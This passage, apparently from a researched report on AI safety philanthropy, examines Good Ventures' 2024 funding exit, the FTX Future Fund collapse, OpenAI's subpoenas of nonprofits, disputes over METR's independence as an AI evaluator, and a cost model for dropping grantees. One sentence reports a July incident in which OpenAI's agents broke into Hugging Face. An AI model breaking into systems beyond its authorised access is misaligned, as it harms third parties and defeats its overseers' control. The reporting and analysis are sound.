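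Moskovitz partly conceded the point. He wrote that he had first tried to take "a scalpel to the problem," but that his impressions when a grant was made poorly predicted whether he would regret it. He could not know every grantee, so he had resorted to "broad strokes." He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, even if supporting it seemed likely to do more good than harm. His account is closer to Habryka's description than to the official announcement, which mentioned only sub-causes.

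Habryka's guesses about who could no longer get money included Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, though he said he was quite uncertain about it. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. The grant shows that the exclusions were either narrower than Habryka feared or less permanent.

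Habryka also claimed in the podcast that Moskovitz became more concerned about reputation some time between mid-2023 and early 2024. After that, he said, a project had to be good and its reputational risk had to be obviously low rather than just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

A made-up example shows how many safe projects such a rule could exclude. Imagine 100 worthwhile projects, of which 80 are safe for the donor's reputation and 20 are not. Staff can see that 50 are safe, but can't tell which of the other 50 are. If they could discuss each doubtful case with the donor and settle it correctly, they would fund all 80 safe projects. Otherwise they fund only 50, and reject 30 safe projects to avoid 20 risky ones.

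Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts linked to and read out at the end. The hosts warned that the episode was "pretty one sided," which Habryka was also unhappy about.

Open Philanthropy's staff had already answered parts of the criticism elsewhere. Habryka had predicted that the staff could no longer recommend a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants, and he called the change huge. Berger agreed that the part was non-trivial but said that whether the change was huge was a judgment call.

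Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, responded to Habryka's claim that it would not fund any policy group even slightly right of center. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He wrote that the boundaries were fuzzy but far from what Habryka described, and that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors. He thought the shortage was of promising groups rather than money, since millions of dollars were available for them.

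Habryka thought the funder had partly caused the shortage. If people expect the main funder to reject conservative groups, fewer people will start them, and the funder will receive few good applications. Both men could be right, because a count of applications doesn't include people who never applied. Moskovitz accepted, based on Habryka's account, that his decisions were having a chilling effect. He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it.

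### Did unusual causes attract other donors or repel them?

Moskovitz and Habryka both wanted AI safety to have more funders but disagreed about how to get them. Moskovitz had seen the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, become less appealing to other donors, and he thought its more controversial work was partly to blame. Habryka replied that early research on unusual questions had attracted several other large donors, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Dropping that research might drive away the people Moskovitz hoped to recruit.

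Other donors' giving through Open Philanthropy doubled in the year after the announcement, which fits Moskovitz's view better. But much of that money had nothing to do with AI. A fund to reduce lead poisoning had raised $104 million for four years of grants, and Open Philanthropy had hired staff to find new partners. Testing his view would require knowing whether donors who joined after June 2024 had held back because of the areas Good Ventures dropped, and no donor is on record as saying so.

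### Lightcone and Rethink Priorities

Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw its support from Lightcone before the announcement. In 2023 it recommended two grants to Lightcone totaling $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. The exit grant cannot have been a response to the June 2024 decision, though it may have been an early sign of the same change of attitude.

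By Habryka's account, the 2023 exit was abrupt. He had expected to explain his plans and needs in more detail, but after six months of delays Open Philanthropy told him it would fund only LessWrong. The exit grant gave Lightcone some money to adjust, as a tie-off grant should, but outsiders can't tell how many months of work it paid for without knowing that work's budget.

The cut also ended an attempt to make the field less dependent on Good Ventures. One of the projects Lightcone had to support without Open Philanthropy was Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to help other wealthy donors find projects to fund. Habryka said he stopped working on it largely because of the cut. He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's decision to leave such work to Tallinn, who already paid for some of it, was not crazy. Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged the effort, and accepted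 a good deal of responsibility for the time the field had lost.

After June 2024, Habryka understood that Lightcone could not expect more grants funded by Good Ventures. The 2023 grants covered two years, so LessWrong probably had about a year of support left when he learned this. That is reasonable notice by the standards foundation staff recommend, though it resulted from the length of the earlier grants and not from an exit plan.

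Over the previous 18 months, Good Ventures had funded much of the work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, including studies of shrimp and farmed insects. Within months of the announcement, the Navigation Fund had promised to sustain the insect research through 2026, but the organization's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities also seems to have lost significant funding for research on digital minds, although that estimate was speculative. It had replaced some of that money, but without any long-term commitment from funders.

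The Navigation Fund gave the insect researchers more than two years to look for lasting support, longer than most grantees get from a departing funder. But they again depended on one donor, whose funding had a known end date.

### The partial return

On October 1, 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, and a few smaller areas such as research on the long-term future, case by case. The phrase "wider range" confirms Muehlhauser's statement that Good Ventures had been restricting conservative policy grants.

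Berger did not explain why Good Ventures had changed its mind. He played down the change because Coefficient could by then send good proposals to other donors. He did not mention invertebrates, wild animals or the rationality community, so the return was limited mostly to subjects close to AI, which Moskovitz had said deserved more of his attention.

More than 15 months had passed since the announcement, and a researcher who had moved to another field might not come back. Decisions made "case by case" also give a new conservative policy group little to plan on. Berger said only that he hoped to develop clearer guidelines over time.

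AI safety funding clearly grew after the reopening, but what the reopening itself paid for is much less clear. The March 2026 letter reports the increase in technical research, and Redwood's $36 million grant came a month after Berger's announcement, but Redwood's work was outside the areas he listed. Neither the letter nor Smith's interview with Berger mentions a grant for digital minds or right-of-center policy. Coefficient's public database has been little help because it has generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures.

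The same problem makes it hard to tell whether Good Ventures has resumed funding shrimp welfare. When Smith described Coefficient as supporting shrimp welfare in September 2026, Berger did not correct him, but the money could have come from Good Ventures or a newer donor. Longview Philanthropy, which also advises donors, was offering a fund for research on digital sentience by the end of 2025, so that field no longer depended entirely on Good Ventures.

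Having more donors will not necessarily make funding for unusual work more secure. Coefficient Giving expects that growing and working with more donors will create a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" toward caution. If a shared fund has to satisfy ten donors, each may object to a different grant. One donor's objection matters much less when donors can pay separately for the work they believe in. Berger told Smith that being weird was a drawback, but that supporting causes without a majority behind them was a healthy role for philanthropy.

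### How well Good Ventures left

The table scores the June 2024 exit on four of the standards for responsible exits.

| Standard | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Good Ventures told affected grantees before the public, but the news surprised them, and it published no timetable | Fair |
| Final grants | It announced none; Lightcone's exit grant belonged to an earlier decision | Unknown |
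| Openness | It gave a general reason and Moskovitz answered critics at length, but it withheld the list of areas | Good on reasons, poor on scope |
| Replacement | Open Philanthropy looked for other donors; the Navigation Fund covered some work and other projects had no secure funding | Fair |

Good Ventures could score well or badly on final grants. It might have privately given every affected group a year's funding, which would make the exit generous. Grantees' supporters had no way to know, so one reader asked Berger for the timetable.

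Good Ventures explained its reasons better than the NoVo Foundation, which stressed the stock market before Peter Buffett described his change of philosophy. Few donors of Moskovitz's wealth have explained an exit to their critics in such detail. He became less willing to do so as the discussion went on, and he avoided discussing specific decisions, because he felt that each new detail gave people in the movement something else to attack.

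Withholding the list seems to have been a mistake even judged by his own goals. He wanted other donors to take over the work, but a donor with $1 million to give could not easily do so without knowing which fields had lost their main funder. He could have named the areas without naming any grantees. Secrecy also gave him little protection, since readers assembled most of a list in the same discussion and then argued about what else might be on it.

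## Pressure on AI safety groups and their funders, 2022–2026

Moskovitz dropped some grantees partly because he was tired of answering for them. Since 2022, AI safety groups and their donors have also faced pressure they did not choose, from a major donor's fraud, a company's subpoenas, and political attacks in the press.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was a grant program financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, chiefly Sam Bankman-Fried. It opened in February 2022 to support work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term risks, and aimed to give at least $100 million that year. In November FTX proved unable to repay its customers, whose deposits Bankman-Fried had misused. The fund's staff resigned on November 10 and warned that the fund would probably fail to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day,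 and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

The fund had given money to organizations at the center of the field. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper critical of AI safety groups, reports that the fund gave $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy and was among Redwood Research's largest donors.

Grantees then had to worry about money they had already received. Under US bankruptcy law, the people winding up a company can often recover payments it made in the two years before it failed, if it was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. A grant fits that description even if the grantee knew nothing of the fraud. For a group that had already spent much of its grant, the collapse was therefore worse than a funder leaving without notice. If the group had spent $400,000 of a $600,000 grant, it might have to return the remaining $200,000 and raise another $400,000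 to repay the rest.

Some recipients of FTX money agreed to give it up. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several effective altruism projects, agreed to pay the FTX bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX sources in 2022.

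Open Philanthropy filled part of the gap. It first paused most new commitments in the affected fields while it worked out how much money was left, then invited stranded grantees to apply. It also raised its standard for new grants because the same donor now had to cover more of the field. A group the Future Fund had judged worth supporting could therefore fail to win a replacement grant even if it had done nothing wrong.

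### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2025 it was trying to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company, and Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, was suing to stop it. Parties to a lawsuit can subpoena outsiders. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names the San Francisco Foundation, Encode, Ekō and the Future of Life Institute among the recipients.

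Encode had three full-time employees. It had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and was campaigning for SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests, and thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a blog post highly critical of the company, reprints them. Several were about Musk, including whether he had helped found Encode or given it money. But OpenAI also asked for the name of every funder, with the amount and date of each gift, and for all documents and communications about SB 53, which would have included Calvin's private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Encode's lawyers objected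 in writing, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied.

Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group, the Midas Project, got a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma. He said it amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether competitors were paying its critics. Kwon called subpoenas a routine step once a group joins a lawsuit and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He also said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate the request down.

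This explanation accounts well enough for the questions about Musk's money but is less convincing for the rest. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee, pointed out that Encode's brief already included funding information, and that Ekō, the Midas Project and another recipient had filed no brief. Page had worked with several of these groups on a letter against the restructuring, so he was not neutral, but anyone can check the court filings. Negotiation could have narrowed the request about SB 53, but OpenAI still chose to ask about a bill that would regulate it while legislators were debating the bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company should avoid becoming "a frightening power".

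Besides legal fees, the recipients may have had trouble getting insurance. According to Futurism, Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after the news coverage. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* quotes him suggesting that making a group uninsurable was another way to limit its speech. Johnston is the only source for the refusals, and he did not show that OpenAI intended them. But his account is plausible, since an insurer has good reason to avoid a tiny client in a dispute with one of the world's richest companies.

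The request for donors' names could also put off funders. A donor who values privacy, or does business with OpenAI, may prefer a grantee that is less likely to have to disclose its records. Moskovitz, a large AI safety funder, had a more direct reason for concern. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Why OpenAI Is Subpoenaing AI Nonprofits* reports that OpenAI's executives suspected he, too, might be backing their critics. This is weak evidence because the article is a repost of a newsletter.

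No known court ruling decides whether OpenAI was entitled to the nonprofits' papers. Calvin said a magistrate judge had criticized OpenAI's approach to gathering evidence in the Musk case more broadly. By May 2026 OpenAI had won the trial against Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026), but that victory did not settle the question of the papers. There may never be a ruling on it, since Kwon said in October 2025 that the period for gathering evidence was over.

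### Grants that ended in 2021

In 2026 Fox News examined about $130 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had awarded for criminal justice reform. The largest recipient, the Alliance for Safety and Justice, got $11.75 million between 2016 and 2018. Color of Change, which has called for defunding the police, got about $3.3 million. Curtis Schube, research director at the conservative watchdog group Center to Advance Security in America, accused the funder of quietly supporting "radical projects". None of the grants Fox listed paid for AI safety.

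The amounts and recipients are documented. Coefficient Giving told Fox that it had stopped this work in late 2021. It said the grants were meant to improve public safety and reduce government spending, and that they had also supported the American Conservative Union. Fox confirms the support for the union, but the $612,000 it received was less than half a percent of the total.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) continued to fund the field after it stopped choosing the grantees. It moved the program into a separate organization, Just Impact, and gave it $50 million spread over three and a half years. If payments began when the program left, they would have continued until about the spring of 2025.

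Fox also held the funder responsible for things grantees said long after their grants. The Free Migration Project, which received $24,000, published a post in 2026 that called for abolishing the federal immigration enforcement agency. Moskovitz had the same experience over San Francisco's district attorney. A funder can leave a field in an orderly way and still have to answer for it five years later, so leaving protects it less than it may expect.

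### METR and the Anthropic shares

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and assesses whether their developers could lose control of them. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that companies give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access that employees have. Two days later Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, claimed on X that METR could not judge Anthropic fairly.

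Good Ventures funds much of the AI safety field and holds Anthropic shares, which Bass (2026) valued at more than $7.7 billion. Bass argued that if Anthropic failed, METR's supporters would lose their money and METR would suffer with them. He concluded that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that Bass's post had nearly 5 million views and said Protos had not checked whether the claims were true.

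Some parts of the argument have much better support than others:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares | Moskovitz confirmed it, and said he gets no personal benefit |
| The shares are worth more than $7 billion | Possible: Forbes put the stake at up to 0.8 percent, and Anthropic's valuation in May was $965 billion |
| METR depends on Good Ventures | Unproven: METR's list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete |
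| Anthropic pays METR | METR denies taking money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models |
| METR has gone easy on Anthropic | Bass's post gives no example |

METR says on its website that it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. The donors it names include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. It also takes money from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, and a pooled fund could pass on money from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy also appears to have recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 to ARC, where METR began as a team before becoming independent in 2023.

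How much an indirect link matters depends on its size. Suppose a pooled fund supplies 10 percent of METR's income, and Good Ventures supplies a fifth of the pool. Good Ventures would then account for 2 percent of METR's income. If Anthropic collapsed and Good Ventures had to halve its giving, METR would lose 1 percent of its income. If Good Ventures instead supplied half of METR's income directly, METR would lose 25 percent. METR or Good Ventures could largely settle this part of the dispute by publishing Good Ventures' actual share of METR's income.

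Bass's argument is stronger when applied to the field as a whole. METR's employees may one day want jobs or grants from organizations that Good Ventures supports, even if no Good Ventures money reaches METR today. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has conceded in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

Personal ties are easier to document than financial dependence. A METR web page, *Holden Karnofsky*, described the co-founder of Open Philanthropy as an unpaid adviser and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. The page dates from 2024, so he may no longer have the role. Open Philanthropy's own rules on such ties required extra disclosure and review for staff who investigated grants. One example in the rules was a staff member whose spouse was an executive at a grantee. Karnofsky's spouse was an executive at a company that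 the grantee, METR, evaluated. This conflict is less obvious but could still influence METR.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a stronger case than Bass because it relies less on the shares. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center it shares with some of them. He adds that METR is too small to check Anthropic and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it.

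Anthropic has since addressed some of this criticism. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees got equipment, office space and internal tools, and METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. Those terms make it harder for Anthropic to suppress a bad result, but METR still can't stay if Anthropic withdraws its access. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to be financially independent, but any evaluator that needs a company's models and documents depends on that company operationally to some extent.

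### The charge of a coordinated campaign

Other critics accused the whole field of manufacturing public alarm. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made the charge in the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, as did *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) in The Blaze, which is more openly partisan. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, also criticized METR, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). His criticism may worry funders more than an article does, because the administration was already threatening foundations over their grantees.

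The most detailed version, in the Stanford Review, alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown of AI, exploiting a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. The Review cited shared donors, old friendships and accounts on the same internet forum as evidence. It also reported that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jacob Coxon 18 minutes before he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic.

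The timing shows that Coxon arranged publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do, but not that funders organized him or the researchers who investigated the July incident. Shared donors are weak evidence of coordination because one foundation supplies much of the field's money, so most groups would have donors in common anyway. Messages between the groups, or grants that required them to take part in a campaign, would be much better evidence, but the newspaper published neither.

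The critics have a better argument about disclosure. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported in April 2026 that Public First Action, a political group that favors AI safeguards, had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to committees that spend money on elections. Anthropic had given the group $20 million on the condition that none of it influence federal elections. The Stanford Review traced one of these committees to Anthropic through the group without mentioning the condition. Anthropic's gift could still have helped indirectly by covering other costs and freeing the group's remaining money for elections.

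Critics also pointed to the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI. Protos reported that Coefficient Giving's records show $3.7 million in direct awards to the center. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors have no control over its reporting. The claim that this money buys alarming articles would need evidence of editorial interference.

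### Did any funder drop a grantee?

The reports on the subpoenas and the 2026 attacks don't name any AI safety funder that dropped or paused a grantee in response, or describe one publicly defending METR. Moskovitz and Alexander Berger both replied to Bass, but only to correct the account of the shares. Moskovitz said they were in his foundation, and Berger said they had not gone to Coefficient Giving.

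Some evidence suggests that funders stayed. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving, dated October 2026. But Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, is a different kind of group from METR, and Coefficient may have approved the grant before September. METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, but that was in August, before the attacks, so it doesn't show how donors reacted. If a funder decided in September to let a grant lapse, outsiders might not notice until 2027 or later.

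The coverage also contains no report that a congressional committee or federal agency opened a formal inquiry into METR, Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving over these claims, although Bass called for one. Committees and prosecutors can begin work without announcing it, so an investigation could still be under way.

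## What the cases share, and which lessons carry over to AI safety funders

Nobody has reported an AI safety funder dropping a grantee because of the attacks of 2026. To judge the harm such an exit might do, funders have to look at older cases, most of them from other fields.

| Case | Trigger | Speed | Facts established first? | Who replaced the money | Cost to funder | Cost to grantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
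| ACORN, 2008–2010 | Concealed theft, then hidden-camera videos | First exits within weeks, others over the next year or more | The theft, yes; the videos, no | A developer at first; later, local foundations funded successors | None recorded | Closed |
| Komen and Planned Parenthood, 2012 | Congressional inquiry and anti-abortion pressure | Reversed three days after the news | No | Small donors and a few rich ones | Perhaps $57 million in a year | None; it gained money |
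| Humane Society, 2018 | Accusations against its chief executive | Donors objected within days | Partly; the board ended its inquiry early | Unknown | None recorded | Revenue fell by an undisclosed amount |
| Oxfam and the UK government, 2018 | Press report of misconduct in 2011 | Days | Partly, by Oxfam's own inquiry | Trading and other donors | None recorded | Over four and a half years without new UK aid |
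| Ford and LAW, 2003 | Misused money, press and congressional criticism | Eight months after the audit, one month after the press series | The misuse, yes | Unknown | A long dispute over its new grant terms | Gone by 2006 |
| NoVo, 2020 | Donor's change of philosophy, falling share prices | Little warning | No accusation | Various sources, in part | Public criticism | Lost jobs and programs |
| Open Society, 2021–2025 | Restructuring | Up to 18 months of support, then more cuts | No accusation | MacKenzie Scott, for one grantee | $200 million to $400 million planned for final grants | Unknown for most |
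| MacArthur in Mexico, to 2020 | New strategy | At least 21 months' notice | No accusation | Ford and others, in part | $15 million in final commitments | Unmeasured |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | The funder's own collapse | Days | No accusation | Open Philanthropy, in part | Bankruptcy | Unpaid grants and repayments |
| Good Ventures, 2024 | Donor's limited attention and reputation | No public timetable | No accusation | The Navigation Fund and others, in part | Criticism and some lost trust | Some projects without secure funding |

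### Patterns and their exceptions

The timing of foundations' decisions often depended more on publicity than on evidence. Komen acted while the inquiry into Planned Parenthood was still open. Ford knew about the audit of LAW for months but announced its exit only after complaints from newspapers and Congress. The Catholic Campaign, however, stopped funding ACORN within weeks, with good grounds, because ACORN had admitted the theft. A funder can act quickly and fairly when nobody disputes the main facts.

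Grantees' other income seems to have mattered more to their survival than whether they had done anything wrong. Oxfam received an official warning and still ended the period with higher income, while NoVo's grantees, which had done nothing wrong, left jobs unfilled. ACORN, the main exception, had members' dues, federal money and many foundation grants, but the same scandal threatened most of that income. Having several funders protects a group only if they wouldn't all leave for the same reason.

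Endowed foundations suffered little when they dropped grantees, while Komen, which raises money from the public, suffered heavily. But an endowment doesn't fully protect a foundation. In 1969, Congress responded to Ford's grants with a law that restricted every private foundation.

These ten cases can't show how often exits go badly. Reporters had little reason to write about a foundation that let a controversial grant lapse if no one objected, so the table probably overstates the usual harm to the funder. It may understate the harm to grantees, because small groups can close without attracting attention.

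### The funder's calculation

A funder that cares only about results might still drop a good grantee to protect its other grants. In the simplest version, it should do so when

*p × s × P > V*

Here *p* is the chance of a scandal, *P* is the value of the rest of the portfolio, *s* is the share of that value a scandal would destroy, and *V* is the value of the grant.

For example, a funder with a $500 million portfolio might have a $1 million grant with a 10 percent chance of causing a scandal. If a scandal would destroy 5 percent of the portfolio's value, or $25 million, the expected loss is $2.5 million and the funder should drop the grant. If it would destroy only 0.5 percent, the expected loss is $250,000 and the funder should keep it. The break-even point is 2 percent, where the expected loss equals the $1 million grant.

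| Chance of scandal | Expected loss if *s* is 0.5% | If *s* is 2% | If *s* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $125,000 | $500,000 | $1.25 million |
| 10% | $250,000 | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| 20% | $500,000 | $2 million | $5 million |

Funders can roughly estimate *p* by counting how many of their past grantees had a scandal, but they have almost no evidence for estimating *s*. Komen raised about 14 percent less than it might otherwise have, but that loss came from dropping a grantee rather than standing by one, and Komen depended on public donations. An endowed foundation would lose staff time, partners and the attention of officials, and none of the foundations in the table has published an estimate of those losses. Two careful people who agree on everything else about a grant could therefore reach opposite decisions because one guesses that *s* is 1 percent and the other guesses 4 percent.

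The simple version also leaves out three things. First, *V* should count only the good a grant does beyond the next best use of the money. If another group could do 80 percent as much good with the same $1 million, dropping the grant loses $200,000 worth of good, and even the smaller expected loss of $250,000 would justify dropping it.

Second, a funder can't always escape a scandal by leaving. Critics blamed Moskovitz for a former grantee's politics and Coefficient Giving for grants that had ended years earlier. Third, leaving can harm other grantees, who may avoid similar work for fear of losing their own money. With these two corrections, the funder should leave when

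*(p − r) × s × P > V + C*

where *r* is the chance that a scandal will hurt the funder even after it leaves, and *C* is the harm to other grantees. If *r* is 5 percent, leaving saves $1.25 million in the example with the larger loss, not $2.5 million. Dropping the $1 million grant then makes sense only if *C* is below $250,000.

Funders are also likely to give too much weight to the risk of a scandal and too little to the loss of a grantee's work, because a scandal is easier to see. It brings headlines and angry trustees. Dropping a grantee may mean that nobody runs a particular experiment or finds a flaw in an AI system, and nobody will tell the foundation what was missed.

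Suppose a funder faces 20 decisions like the one above and believes that *s* is 5 percent when it is really 0.5 percent. Under the simple version, it drops all 20 groups and gives up $20 million of value to avoid $5 million of expected damage, a net loss of $15 million. The opposite mistake would be worse. If the funder believed that *s* was 0.5 percent when it was really 5 percent, it would keep all 20 groups, gaining $20 million of value but taking on $50 million of expected damage, a net loss of $30 million.

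But the careless funder would probably discover its mistake. With 20 independent grants and a 10 percent chance of scandal for each, the chance of at least one scandal is 88 percent. The overcautious funder would see no scandals and could take this as proof that its policy worked. To have a chance of correcting itself, it would need to record the damage it feared when it dropped each group, then check a few years later what the group did and whether any scandal came.

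### What is different about AI safety

Coefficient Giving supplies about 60 percent of AI safety's outside money, by one unverified estimate, so a group it drops has few other funders to turn to. Most of that money comes from a living couple who can change their minds and who feel criticism personally. The field is also small enough for critics to treat its organizations as one network, as they did with METR, Redwood Research and the Tarbell Center in 2026.

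AI safety groups face richer opponents than most charities do. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a political committee that favors light regulation of AI, planned to spend $125 million during the year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the committee $25 million. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave a combined $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The committee was trying to influence at least 48 races for Congress.

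The 1969 Act forbids private foundations from responding with election spending of their own. Anthropic (2026) has doubled its gifts to Public First Action to $40 million, again on the condition that the group not use the money to influence elections. Leading the Future spends on candidates, and the reports don't describe it attacking a safety nonprofit. Still, a group that depends on officials' goodwill has reason to worry about opponents with that much influence.

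Many people in the field also think they have little time. If the most important decisions about AI will come within four years, a group that spends two years replacing a funder loses half the time it has to influence those decisions. A field that loses officials' trust for two years loses the same amount of time, so short timelines make both hasty exits by funders and scandals more harmful.

### New money from AI companies

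Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI fortunes will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The projection also covers every cause, but if 1 percent of the money went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, about two and a half times what Coefficient gave for technical safety research in 2025. In March 2026, Coefficient was already preparing for faster growth in 2027 and 2028.

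Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated these pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. AP's *Philanthropy Anthropic* (2026) later put the valuation at $965 billion. If the founders still own the same share of the company, their pledges are now worth about $96 billion on paper. Other employees have made smaller pledges.

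Grantees may have to wait for this money. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy. They may also hire the advisers the field already uses, such as Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy, which would give the field more donors but not many more people deciding what to fund.

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, expects the money to favor groups that test AI models, do alignment research or write governance proposals that companies can accept. It thinks harsher critics of the industry, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), will get little. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient could also have refused because it disagreed with the group's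 methods, and outsiders can't tell which reason is the real one.

Some groups won't take the money at all. METR has rules against such donations and told Transformer that it is stricter in practice than they require. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. When Transformer checked, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees.

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, is potentially an even larger source of funding. It held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, almost all of it in OpenAI equity and rights to shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded about $41 million in grants that year. In 2024, it gave $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund that has since disbanded, according to Observer's *Bret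 Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

In March 2026 Bret Taylor, the OpenAI Foundation's chair, said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, including on independent testing of AI models and research on their safety (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It has announced $250 million to help workers and economies adapt to AI (The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик*) and $50 million for 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)). These totals don't show how much will go to AI safety.

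The law also doesn't force the foundation to spend quickly. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains that it is legally a public charity, so the 5 percent payout rule for private foundations doesn't apply. Five percent of $167 billion would be more than $8 billion a year, while the foundation has approved $1 billion, or 0.6 percent.

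The OpenAI Foundation's independence from OpenAI is doubtful. In January 2026 all but one of its board members also sat on the company's board. But in September it added Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, to its board. There is also some evidence that it tolerates critics: it gave $450,000 in general support, without special limits on advocacy, to PICO California, a member of a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. A harder test would be whether the foundation renews a grant to a safety group that has just published damaging findings about OpenAI's models.

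OpenAI has used a safer arrangement for a smaller sum. It gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects the fund selects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The company can decline to give again, but it can't cut off an individual researcher's grant.

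### Give notice and final grants: holds

This lesson applies more strongly in AI safety than in most fields. If a group needs four years instead of two to replace an $800,000 annual grant, the funding gap left after one year's notice grows from $200,000 to $900,000. Research groups also lose people quickly when their funding is uncertain, because AI companies can offer many of them jobs.

The new money may help a group that tests models find another funder sooner, but it will probably do little for a group that campaigns against the AI companies. A funder should therefore base each group's notice period and final grant on who else would plausibly fund it, rather than apply one period to every group.

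Notice should also reach other donors, which Good Ventures made difficult in 2024 by withholding its list of areas.

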